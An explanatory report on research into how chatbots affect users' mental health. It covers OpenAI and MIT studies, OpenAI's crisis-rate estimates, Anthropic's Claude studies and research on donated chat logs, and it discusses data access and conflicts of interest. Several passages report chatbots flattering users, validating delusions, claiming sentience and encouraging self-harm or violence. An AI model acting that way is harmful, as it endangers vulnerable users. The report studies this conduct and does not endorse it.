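# Keeping research on AI's psychological effects credible when it depends on company data

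## Why does research on AI's psychological effects need company data?

Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, psychologists, psychiatrists and computer scientists have studied how talking to them regularly affects people. They measure psychosocial outcomes, which are effects on a person's mental or social life, such as loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot, delusions or suicidal thinking. Some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companions built for friendship or romance. Far more people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and some discuss their personal troubles with them too.

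In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The newest official figure comes from *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, which reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. In Britain, 31% of regular users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support (Enock and Margetts, *Large Language Models in the UK*). OpenAI told reporters shortly before December 3, 2026 that ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

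Surveys like these need no company's cooperation, but they capture only what people remember and choose to report. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 91.7% rated it somewhat or very helpful. That is weak evidence of safety, since someone whose chatbot agrees with a delusion may also find it helpful. The survey also offered little way to judge the quality or clinical appropriateness of the advice, as AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, noted. Parents and doctors often could not judge it either, because 63.3% of these young users had told nobody. Much of what is known therefore comes from short studies or the companies' own disclosures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), which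 suggests that Congress fund studies lasting more than a year.

### What the developer holds

Developers have a fuller record, because every message to a hosted chatbot passes through their systems, which normally store the conversation as a chat log. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning non-profit, has collected researchers' accounts of what they lack. The researchers want transcripts at a minimum, but they would learn far more if they could follow one anonymous user across many sessions and see how features such as memory, which carries details from old conversations into new ones, change what happens.

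The case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, shows why researchers want months of data rather than single sessions. According to court filings that the Center describes, Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to treat it as a confidant over the following months. The public knows this because his family searched for the records and then sued.

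Besides chat logs, a company's usage data includes other material, such as the history of the product itself. The model behind ChatGPT changes, sometimes within a conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes both an update to the default model and the rerouting of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Without a record of these changes, a researcher can easily attribute one model's replies to another. Companies also adjust system prompts (standing instructions that the company places ahead of the conversation) and the reward signals used in training, both of which, GAO explains, affect how readily a chatbot flatters its user.

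Product experiments are another source of data. Software companies commonly test a change by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with everyone else. A developer that tested a warmer tone this way would have good evidence of how warmth affects people's habits, and outsiders might never learn of the test. Finally, developers keep safety flags. An automated classifier, a program that labels conversations without a person reading them, attaches these flags to conversations that seem to involve problems such as suicide or psychosis.

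Even all of this data would leave gaps, because chat logs record what people typed, not whether they later lost a job or entered hospital. The most informative studies would therefore link usage data to questionnaires or medical records.

People disagree about why companies keep their data to themselves. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) largely blames deliberate opacity. Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 300,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok leaked in 2025, some containing users' names and passwords.

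Researchers can also do some of this work without the companies. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, points out that a person's social media data is entangled with other people's, whereas a chat log has one user, who can consent, export it and donate it. Masiello, whose consulting firm works for several AI companies, adds that researchers can build their own chatbot environments and run experiments there. Chat logs still raise some privacy concerns for others, because people tell chatbots a good deal about their partners, parents and friends. These methods may well be enough for studying common experiences, such as feeling less lonely after a conversation, but researchers are unlikely to recruit enough people this way to study rare harms.

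### Why rare harms need very large samples

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If those rates are right, a random sample of 1,000 users would include on average 0.7 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The sample would have about an even chance of including nobody in the first group. The Pew survey of 5,119 adults included roughly 2,500 chatbot users, so at the same rates it would include about two people in the first group and four in the second.

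Researchers need many more cases than that to say anything about who is affected, or after what kind of use. A study would need about 143,000 users (100 ÷ 0.0007) to expect 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, and about 67,000 to expect 100 with signs of suicidal planning. Comparisons also require large samples. If a new version of a chatbot halved the rate of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.075%, a team would need about 31,000 users on each version to detect the change by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm). University studies rarely come near such numbers, but a large developer has them every day. Researchers can instead seek out people who have already come to harm, but they can't calculate a rate from those cases because nobody knows how many users the cases came from.

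A small percentage of users can still be a large number of people. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, considered OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% alongside the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive had recently reported. 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people.

Even in a large dataset, labelling errors can outnumber real cases when the event is rare. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag only one in 1,000 of the rest. If 700 in a million users have the signs, it would find 630 of them but also flag about 1,000 people without them. Most of the flags would be wrong, and the apparent rate would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives in order to find real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can shift its figures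 significantly. To check a published rate, an outsider would therefore need the classifier's definitions and error rates, and a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

### Cause, coincidence and plans made in advance

In an observational study, researchers record what people do and how they fare without intervening. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier, chatbots may have made them so, or lonely people may have sought chatbots out. Both can be true, and the Congressional Research Service describes a possible cycle in which lonelier people spend more time with chatbots and then grow lonelier still. Adjusting statistically for factors such as age and earlier loneliness helps, but researchers can adjust only for factors that were measured.

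A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. For example, one group might get a chatbot with memory and another the same chatbot without it. Random assignment spreads prior loneliness and other differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a later difference too large to be luck probably comes from the memory feature. Trials tend to be short, though, volunteers may not resemble other users, and no ethics board would approve a trial meant to drive people into crisis. An outside team can randomise a few hundred or a few thousand recruits, but it needs the developer to randomise the live product's behaviour across tens of thousands of accounts.

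Preregistration means publishing a study's questions, outcomes and analysis plan before anyone knows the results. If a team tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% threshold. A public plan makes it obvious if the team later reports only that outcome. But company logs usually exist before the study does, and a plan is a much weaker safeguard if someone at the company has already looked at them.

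A researcher has a conflict of interest when he or she stands to gain or lose depending on the answer. Having one is not in itself misconduct. In this field, the conflict usually comes from an industry tie, such as funding, employment or co-authorship with a company that has a stake in the result. The Center for Humane Technology has a stake on the other side because it advised the Raine family's lawyers. Like Masiello, it discloses the connection.

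### One study, from question to press release

Suppose a university team wants to know whether memory makes lonely users more dependent on a chatbot, and the developer agrees to help.

A company can influence research before a study begins by choosing which questions to support. It might welcome a project on loneliness in general but decline one on its product's memory feature, which it is about to promote. This produces no false findings, but it leaves the question about memory unanswered.

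Next, someone has to decide which accounts to include in the sample. Reasonable-sounding rules (adults only, active for the past three months, no deleted accounts) would exclude teenagers and anyone who left the service after a bad experience. Product settings can also change during the study. If the company makes the chatbot less flattering halfway through, or reroutes distressed users to a different model, the effect of memory gets mixed up with the effect of the update, and the team may not know that there was an update.

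Researchers have just as much choice in how they measure dependence. They could use hours of use, a questionnaire score or a classifier's label. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and a looser definition would count more people. Experts disagree on such matters in good faith. Clinicians who rated chatbot responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

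If company staff run the analysis code and share only totals, the research team cannot try other reasonable ways of analyzing the data. An average effect near zero might hide a large one among the heaviest users, and the team could not detect it from the totals.

Publication depends on the data access agreement, the contract that sets which data the team may use and on what conditions. The agreement may give the company a right of pre-publication review, which lets it see a manuscript before release and comment on, delay, change or block it. Researchers can also feel pressure without such a clause. The Center for Humane Technology observes that those who rely on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

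The last issue is publicity. OpenAI's October 2025 post opens with a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Further down, it reports that clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesired responses. The figures have different baselines and do not contradict each other, but a reporter in a hurry will probably use the first one.

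None of these steps requires bad faith. Privacy rules, engineering schedules and a cautious legal department could produce most of them.

### Four kinds of dependence

A study can depend on a company for data, money, staff or permission. The company may supply the records and decide what they contain. It may pay for the study, or be a possible funder of the next one. Its employees may design the study, run the analysis or write the paper, often because nobody else understands the logs. The company may also be able to stop the study or its publication, by contract or by closing an account.

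Company funding, control over data and control over publication often occur together, but they don't have to, and each needs a different remedy. A professor with a government grant and no company co-author may still work from a data extract that the company prepared, under a contract that lets it block the paper. The funding statement would show no company involvement. Conversely, a company could pay for a survey through an independent foundation and have no control over the data or the publication.

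Bias, meaning a systematic error that moves a result away from the truth, is a separate problem from outsiders being unable to check that result. A company analyst may calculate a rate correctly, without bias, from logs that no outsider will ever see. A campaign group may draw sweeping conclusions from a lopsided set of public conversations, and anyone can show why those conclusions are biased. Critics who call every in-house study biased are claiming to know something they don't. But a company's assurance that its data are complete doesn't replace an outside check, and the Center notes that even academic partners have to trust that the data they receive are accurate and complete.

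### What makes a finding credible

A finding is credible if it could have gone against the company, would have been published if it had, and can be checked by someone else.

Whether a study could have produced a result unfavorable to the company depends on its design. A study that measures only satisfaction fails this test. So does a one-week study of 1,000 random users that finds no psychosis, because at OpenAI's rates it had about an even chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania.

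It is harder to establish whether an unwelcome result would have been published, because that concerns something that did not happen. A company or research team may publish selectively, releasing some results and withholding or reframing others depending on what they show. A preregistered plan helps, as does a contract that lets the company comment on a paper but not veto it. A public list of every project the company has approved, including those that never led to a paper, would help more.

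Other researchers can check a study to different degrees. For the most basic check, they get the exact definitions and the analysis code. It is better if a second team can work on the same records, perhaps inside a secure research environment, where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. Repeating the study on another company's chatbot also tests whether the effect is specific to one product or applies to chatbots generally.

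Credible findings can still be wrong. The three conditions for credibility apply equally whether or not a study finds harm, and a company-funded study that finds no harm can meet them all.

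## What have AI companies' own and joint studies of their users shown?

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the first large pair of studies of the psychosocial outcomes of ChatGPT use to draw on the company's own systems. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined how people were already using the product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial. The same eleven people, four from OpenAI and seven from the Media Lab, wrote both papers. OpenAI's researchers are listed first on the platform study and the Media Lab's on the trial.

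OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers and ran the platform analysis themselves, after consulting MIT about the survey questions. The two teams designed, ran and analysed the trial together, and OpenAI removed personal details from the trial's conversations before passing them to MIT. Neither paper's main text has a funding or competing-interest statement. The author lists show that OpenAI employees took part, but not who paid for the trial, which gave $100 to each of the 981 people who finished it.

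### Three million conversations that nobody read

For the platform study, OpenAI wrote 25 automated classifiers. Each is a prompt that has a language model check a conversation for one thing, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot has used a pet name. Five of them detect broad themes (loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence). The other 20 are narrower and run only when a related broad classifier has found a match. OpenAI made about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and the study kept the labels but not the text.

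The sample was drawn from users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day OpenAI identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and anyone who appeared on the list even once stayed in the study as a "power user". The comparison group was a random sample of other voice users. People who only typed were in neither group, and both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

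Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often. But emotional use varied widely even among power users. OpenAI looked closely at about 6,000 of them who spoke mainly English. Most triggered most classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

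OpenAI also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey probably missed some of the most relevant users, because it appeared as a pop-up on the website while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Only around 400 respondents had spoken enough English for OpenAI to compare their answers with their conversations.

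Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time, fitting a straight line to each person's daily share of emotional conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small group's sloped upwards. The downward slopes are hard to interpret because people entered the sample on one of their heaviest days of use, so some would probably have drifted back towards their usual habits whatever effect ChatGPT had on them. The analysis also required at least 14 days of use, which excluded people who stopped using ChatGPT quickly.

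OpenAI released the classifier prompts, so anyone can run them on other chat logs, but this doesn't let outsiders check the published rates. OpenAI tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and its accuracy on the three million real conversations could be quite different. Even OpenAI's staff would need whatever logs the company still holds to check the rates, because the study stored none.

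### What the trial tested

The platform data could not show whether ChatGPT changed anyone. OpenAI's researchers also thought that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so the two teams recruited volunteers instead of testing changes on the live product. They enrolled 2,539 people, gave each a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

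The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a reserved and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned what participants talked about. One group got daily personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, another got daily practical prompts, such as how to budget, and a third chose its own topics. About 109 people finished the study in each of the nine resulting conditions. People in the voice conditions could still type, which probably blurred the differences between modes.

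The trial used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, social contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (signs of addiction such as withdrawal symptoms). The teams preregistered two questions, whether the mode affected these outcomes and whether the type of conversation did. They did not preregister a question about time spent.

More than 60% of those enrolled did not finish. If one version of the chatbot had driven away the people it upset, comparing only finishers would make that version look better than it was. The smallest condition still had 99 finishers, so no version seems to have lost far more people than the others, but different kinds of people could have left each version.

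On the platform, most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, but this difference alone could not show whether voice makes people emotional. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that it does, and the chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in the text condition than in either voice condition. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

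### Findings that did not last

In the March 2025 version, among people who had spent similar amounts of time with ChatGPT, voice users ended the study less lonely and less dependent than text users, and had less problematic use. With long use, however, the neutral voice was associated with less social contact and more problematic use than text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and problematic use.

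These effects were small. Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.877, so people mostly ended the month about as lonely as they began it. Time spent most altered the effect of non-personal conversation on social contact, where the coefficient was 0.05.

The comparison between modes also had a flaw. The researchers assigned the mode at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and the mode may have influenced that choice. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing only people who talked for equally long would hide that harm. Phang and colleagues' summary is confusing on this point. They report better outcomes for voice users "when controlling for usage duration" but then write that the difference largely disappears once duration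 is taken into account.

Chance is another possible explanation. Two comparisons between modes and two between conversation types, on each of four outcomes, make 16 tests, and allowing each effect to vary with time spent adds 16 more. If nothing had any effect, 32 tests would still produce one or two "significant" results on average at the 5% threshold, and the March version had more than that.

A detail in one of its regression tables might explain the excess. The table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the number of independent data points. Five weekly records for each of 981 people would make 4,905 rows, and subtracting nine for the terms in the model gives exactly 4,896. If the analysis treated those rows as coming from different people, it overstated the certainty of the results. In the extreme case, where each person's five records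 were identical, a result with a p-value of 0.32, too weak to report as a finding, would appear with a p-value of about 0.025. The number could also be a harmless reporting error, and someone with the data and code could quickly determine which explanation is right.

Fang, Liu and colleagues later revised the paper. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the new version, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions for either preregistered question. The new abstract doesn't explain the change. It emphasizes instead that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

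### Did heavier use make people worse off?

This is now the trial's main finding, and it rests on the part of the study that the researchers did not randomise. Critics rightly object that lonely or distressed people may simply have used ChatGPT more. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that such exploratory analyses cannot identify causes.

The critics also argue that the researchers should have modelled the change in each person's score rather than the final score. They imagine a participant who starts with the maximum loneliness score of 32, uses the chatbot heavily and finishes at 22. That person has improved a lot but is still lonelier than most, so the critics fear the model would link heavy use with loneliness.

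This second objection is much weaker, because the model already adjusts for starting scores. In simplified form it is:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × time spent

Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives:

change in score = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × time spent

The coefficient for time spent, c, is the same in both. In effect, the model compares the imagined participant with others who started at 32. If most of them finished near 30, a heavy user who finished at 22 would be evidence that heavy use goes with improvement.

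The adjustment isn't perfect. Questionnaires measure loneliness imprecisely, so two people with the same starting score may not be equally lonely, and the lonelier of the two may use the chatbot more. The published correlations for social contact allow a rough check on how much starting differences matter:

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Starting social contact and time spent | −0.09 |
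| Time spent and change in social contact | −0.217 |
| Starting social contact and change in social contact | −0.069 |

(Phang and colleagues name the wrong variable in the sentence that gives the last figure, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) People with less social contact at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more, as the critics suspected. But they also tended to gain social contact over the month, which should have made heavy use look better. Adjusting for starting contact barely changes the main correlation, from −0.217 to about −0.225.

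Differences in starting social contact therefore don't explain the result, but something that happened during the month still could. A person whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and a first-day questionnaire would miss this. To separate such events from any effect of use, researchers would need to randomly assign how much people use ChatGPT, for example by asking some to talk to it for 30 minutes a day and others for five.

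Use in this trial was also fairly light, even among "heavy" users. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The critics reasonably doubt that so little use would do much harm. For the same reason, the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and the critics warn against reading their argument as evidence of safety.

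Participants were on average less lonely after the study, but this is a poor finding to rely on because the trial had no group without a chatbot. People may have become less lonely because of the season, because they were taking part in a study, or because people who join at a bad moment tend to recover anyway. The same problem applies to the finding that participants socialised less on average. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a group without a chatbot among the things they would improve if they ran the trial again.

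The researchers measured loneliness and social contact at the start of the trial, but didn't measure emotional dependence and problematic use until the end of the first week. Any attachment to the chatbot that people formed within days would therefore be included in their starting scores. The trial can show whether dependence grew between the first week and the fourth, but it could have missed most of a rapid effect.

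*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, which Microsoft Research published, followed 149 people for five weeks. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to use one of four commercial chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. Perceived attachment to AI rose significantly in the group encouraged to use chatbots this way. The study was small and exploratory, but its comparison group helps rule out seasonal and other changes as explanations, which the OpenAI and MIT trial could not do.

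### How OpenAI and MIT announced the results

Most people who heard about the two studies did not read the papers. OpenAI and the Media Lab wrote a joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which differs from the papers in several places.

The announcement describes the platform study as an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The nearest figure in the paper is the 36 million classifications, but most readers would take an interaction to mean a conversation, and there were about 3 million of those. The announcement also attributes the trial to the MIT team, although OpenAI's staff helped to design, run and analyse it. This makes the trial seem more independent of the company than it was.

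The announcement also reported some findings differently. It linked "voice modes" in general to worse outcomes after prolonged daily use, whereas Phang and colleagues reported this only for the neutral voice. It said heavy users with many emotional conversations were "significantly more likely" to consider ChatGPT a friend, but omitted that the comparison between conversations and survey answers covered only about 400 people.

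The announcement's first finding, that emotional engagement is rare in real-world use, is better supported. The sample consisted of voice users, who triggered the classifiers far more often than people who typed, so the rate for ChatGPT as a whole is probably lower. But the finding is about conversations and doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users at the time had emotional ones.

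OpenAI and MIT warned that nobody had peer-reviewed the work, that four weeks might be too short, that the classifiers were imperfect and that the link between extended use and worse outcomes might not be causal. They did not mention that the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, that 1,558 people failed to finish or that the first measurement of dependence came late. The announcement on OpenAI's website still includes the findings about voice and conversation type that the revised paper dropped, and it does not mention the revision.

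OpenAI put its name to a finding that its heaviest users fared worse, and news coverage concentrated on that finding, so this does not look like an attempt to bury bad news. The company's internal response was less encouraging. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the study gave safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea was dropped until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The sceptics had a point about the design, but a prompt to take a break is easy to add and hardly needs proof that heavy use causes harm.

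### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

OpenAI's next major release, in October 2025, had no outside co-authors and reported estimated rates rather than testing a hypothesis. Its weekly estimates were 0.07% of users for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for suicidal planning and 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The shares of messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent (a wider category than the one for users) and 0.03% for emotional attachment.

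OpenAI produced these rates by defining the behaviour it was looking for, refining the definitions with clinicians and searching its traffic with automated classifiers. It published summaries of the definitions, but not the conversations or enough information about the classifiers' errors for anyone else to recalculate the rates.

To see how far such errors could distort the figure for suicidal planning, suppose that 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) really are showing signs of it. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

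| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of suicidal planning | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Not showing signs | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true rate, and only about 12% of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to show a helpline number, but the 1.1% figure is useless as an estimate of how many people are suicidal without a correction.

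By the same arithmetic, a classifier with 99% specificity would falsely flag about 1% of users, but OpenAI's figure was 0.15%. If that was the raw share of users flagged, the specificity must have been at least about 99.85%, since otherwise false alarms alone would have exceeded the total. Either the classifier produced far fewer false alarms than the one in the example, or OpenAI corrected the figure or added a second stage of checking.

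Such calculations cannot show how many cases the classifier missed. If it caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.30%. If it caught 90% but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, the true rate would be about 0.06%. OpenAI's published figure is consistent with both rates, which differ by a factor of five.

The estimates also cover only a single week. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year is between 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, and close to 8%, if they are different people each week. OpenAI could work out the yearly figure by following anonymous accounts over time, as it did with the power users. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT contributes to suicidal thoughts.

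### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic has published two large studies of its own chatbot. In both, language models labelled and summarised conversations so that the researchers mostly saw patterns across many users rather than individual chat logs.

Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid consumer accounts. After filtering out other uses, such as writing stories, it found 131,484 conversations (2.9%) in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play for emotional reasons. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the total. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. The first study counted conversations and the second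 counted messages, and their categories differed, but both found that these uses are a small share of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. Neither result applies to companion apps.

Anthropic also reported that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, and that people's language became slightly more positive as conversations went on. The change in language is weak evidence of benefit because it compares only the start and end of a conversation, and a person's mood can improve during a conversation even if they are becoming more isolated over several months. A chatbot that agreed with everything users said might well produce the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledged that it had measured expressed language rather than lasting effects, and that it had not studied dependence.

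The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for harm. Anthropic staff and outside academics analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will leave a person with distorted beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A chatbot could distort someone's beliefs, for example, by confirming their belief that their neighbours are persecuting them.

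Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. For value judgements the figure was about one in 2,100 and for actions about one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. These figures describe only potential because the researchers could see Claude endorse a false belief, but in most cases could not see whether the person went on to hold it or act on it.

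These rates are hard to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users. If each conversation had an independent one-in-1,300 chance of being a severe case, someone who had 20 conversations in a week would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one severe case that week. But if a few vulnerable people account for most of the cases, as OpenAI's platform study might suggest, the share of users affected would be far lower. Anthropic has the account records needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

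Two results were awkward for Anthropic. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated conversations with this potential more favorably than others. The increase is hard to interpret because it comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the people who leave ratings may have changed as much as Claude did. The higher ratings are another reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence of safety, and a company that trains its models to win approval may make the problem worse.

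Outsiders can debate whether Anthropic's definitions are sensible and apply them to conversations that people have donated. But they can't draw a new sample of Claude's traffic, read the conversations that the classifiers didn't flag, or test whether the increase remains when they compare the same kinds of users in both years.

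## What can researchers learn without the company's cooperation?

Both the developer and the user can see a chatbot conversation, and thousands of users have agreed to share theirs with researchers. Researchers have also built their own chatbots and sent test messages to commercial models.

### Conversations that users donate

In data donation, users export their own chat logs and give them to researchers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* to study Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users have designed. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults about their chatbot use and well-being, and paid $4 for the survey and another $20 to anyone who also shared conversations. 237 people shared 4,664 sessions, which contained 464,687 messages.

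The logs and the survey gave very different impressions of how people used the app. Only 11.8% of survey respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. In the logs, 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. One such conversation doesn't make someone a companion user, and many sessions were role-play. Still, researchers with only the survey could have put companionship at about a tenth of users or about half, depending on which question they used.

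People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being on all three measures. The study measured each person's well-being only once, so it can't show whether this use lowered their well-being or unhappy people turned to chatbots for companionship.

Donors also differed from the people who only answered the survey. The team's own analysis of who donated gives these differences (for the scales, the change is for one extra unit):

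| Characteristic | Change in odds of donating | Used in the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer history with Character.AI | +28% | Yes |
| Being single | +49% | Yes |
| More willing to disclose personal matters | +46% | No |
| More intensive chatbot use | −43% | No |
| Higher well-being | −17% | No |

(The paper's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its regression table has the opposite result.)

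To correct for these differences, Zhang and colleagues used a method that the economist James Heckman developed. It first gives each person a score, z, that predicts whether they will donate. The main analysis then covers only the donors and includes an extra term based on that score:

well-being = effects of companionship and other factors + c × λ(z) + error

Here λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The term is largest for people who seemed unlikely to donate but did anyway. They probably had some unmeasured reason for donating, and the term is meant to stop that reason from distorting the result.

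The correction probably achieves little here. The team predicted donation only from age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, not from intensity of use, self-disclosure or well-being. The method works best when some factor, such as a randomly chosen payment, affects donation but not well-being. In this study, every factor that predicted donation also appeared in the main analysis, so the correction depends heavily on the assumption that unmeasured differences follow a bell curve.

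More reassuringly, two of the three measures of companionship came from all 1,131 people, and both were associated with lower well-being. But no correction of this kind can account for donors choosing which conversations to share.

Donated logs can also lack context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) began with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, and had 145 left after very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real life were removed. The transcripts didn't include each character's settings, so if a character responded coldly to someone in distress, the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform's model was responsible or a user had designed the character to be cold.

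### People who report harm

At OpenAI's estimated rate, a sample of 237 donors probably wouldn't include anyone with signs of psychosis or mania, so some researchers have looked for people who already believe a chatbot harmed them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 such people, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model. The Stanford-led team found participants through a support group, media coverage and word of mouth. It excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the finding that all 19 showed delusional thinking reflects how the team chose its sample.

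The logs are most useful for showing how these conversations develop. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, although this doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because they may already have been more absorbed.

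The team found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. The percentages are imprecise because the sample is small, but one authentic log is enough to show that a commercial chatbot can encourage or facilitate self-harm.

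Gemini labelled the messages. It flagged 133 as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and agreed with only 82 of the flags, which shows why human checks matter. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence after such messages, 33.3% and 17%. Outsiders can't easily settle which is right, because Moore and colleagues are withholding the full logs to protect participants. Readers of a study based on company data face a similar problem. The project also had industry ties, since OpenAI and Google gave credits for using their models and OpenAI made a gift.

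The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied some of those logs, has also collected written accounts from users and their relatives and friends. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians coded 185 of these accounts. They identified delusions in 102, and in 50 of those they found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. The researchers could not verify the accounts or any diagnoses. Two of them receive OpenAI funding for other research, and another runs the Human Line Project, so there are potential conflicts of interest in both directions.

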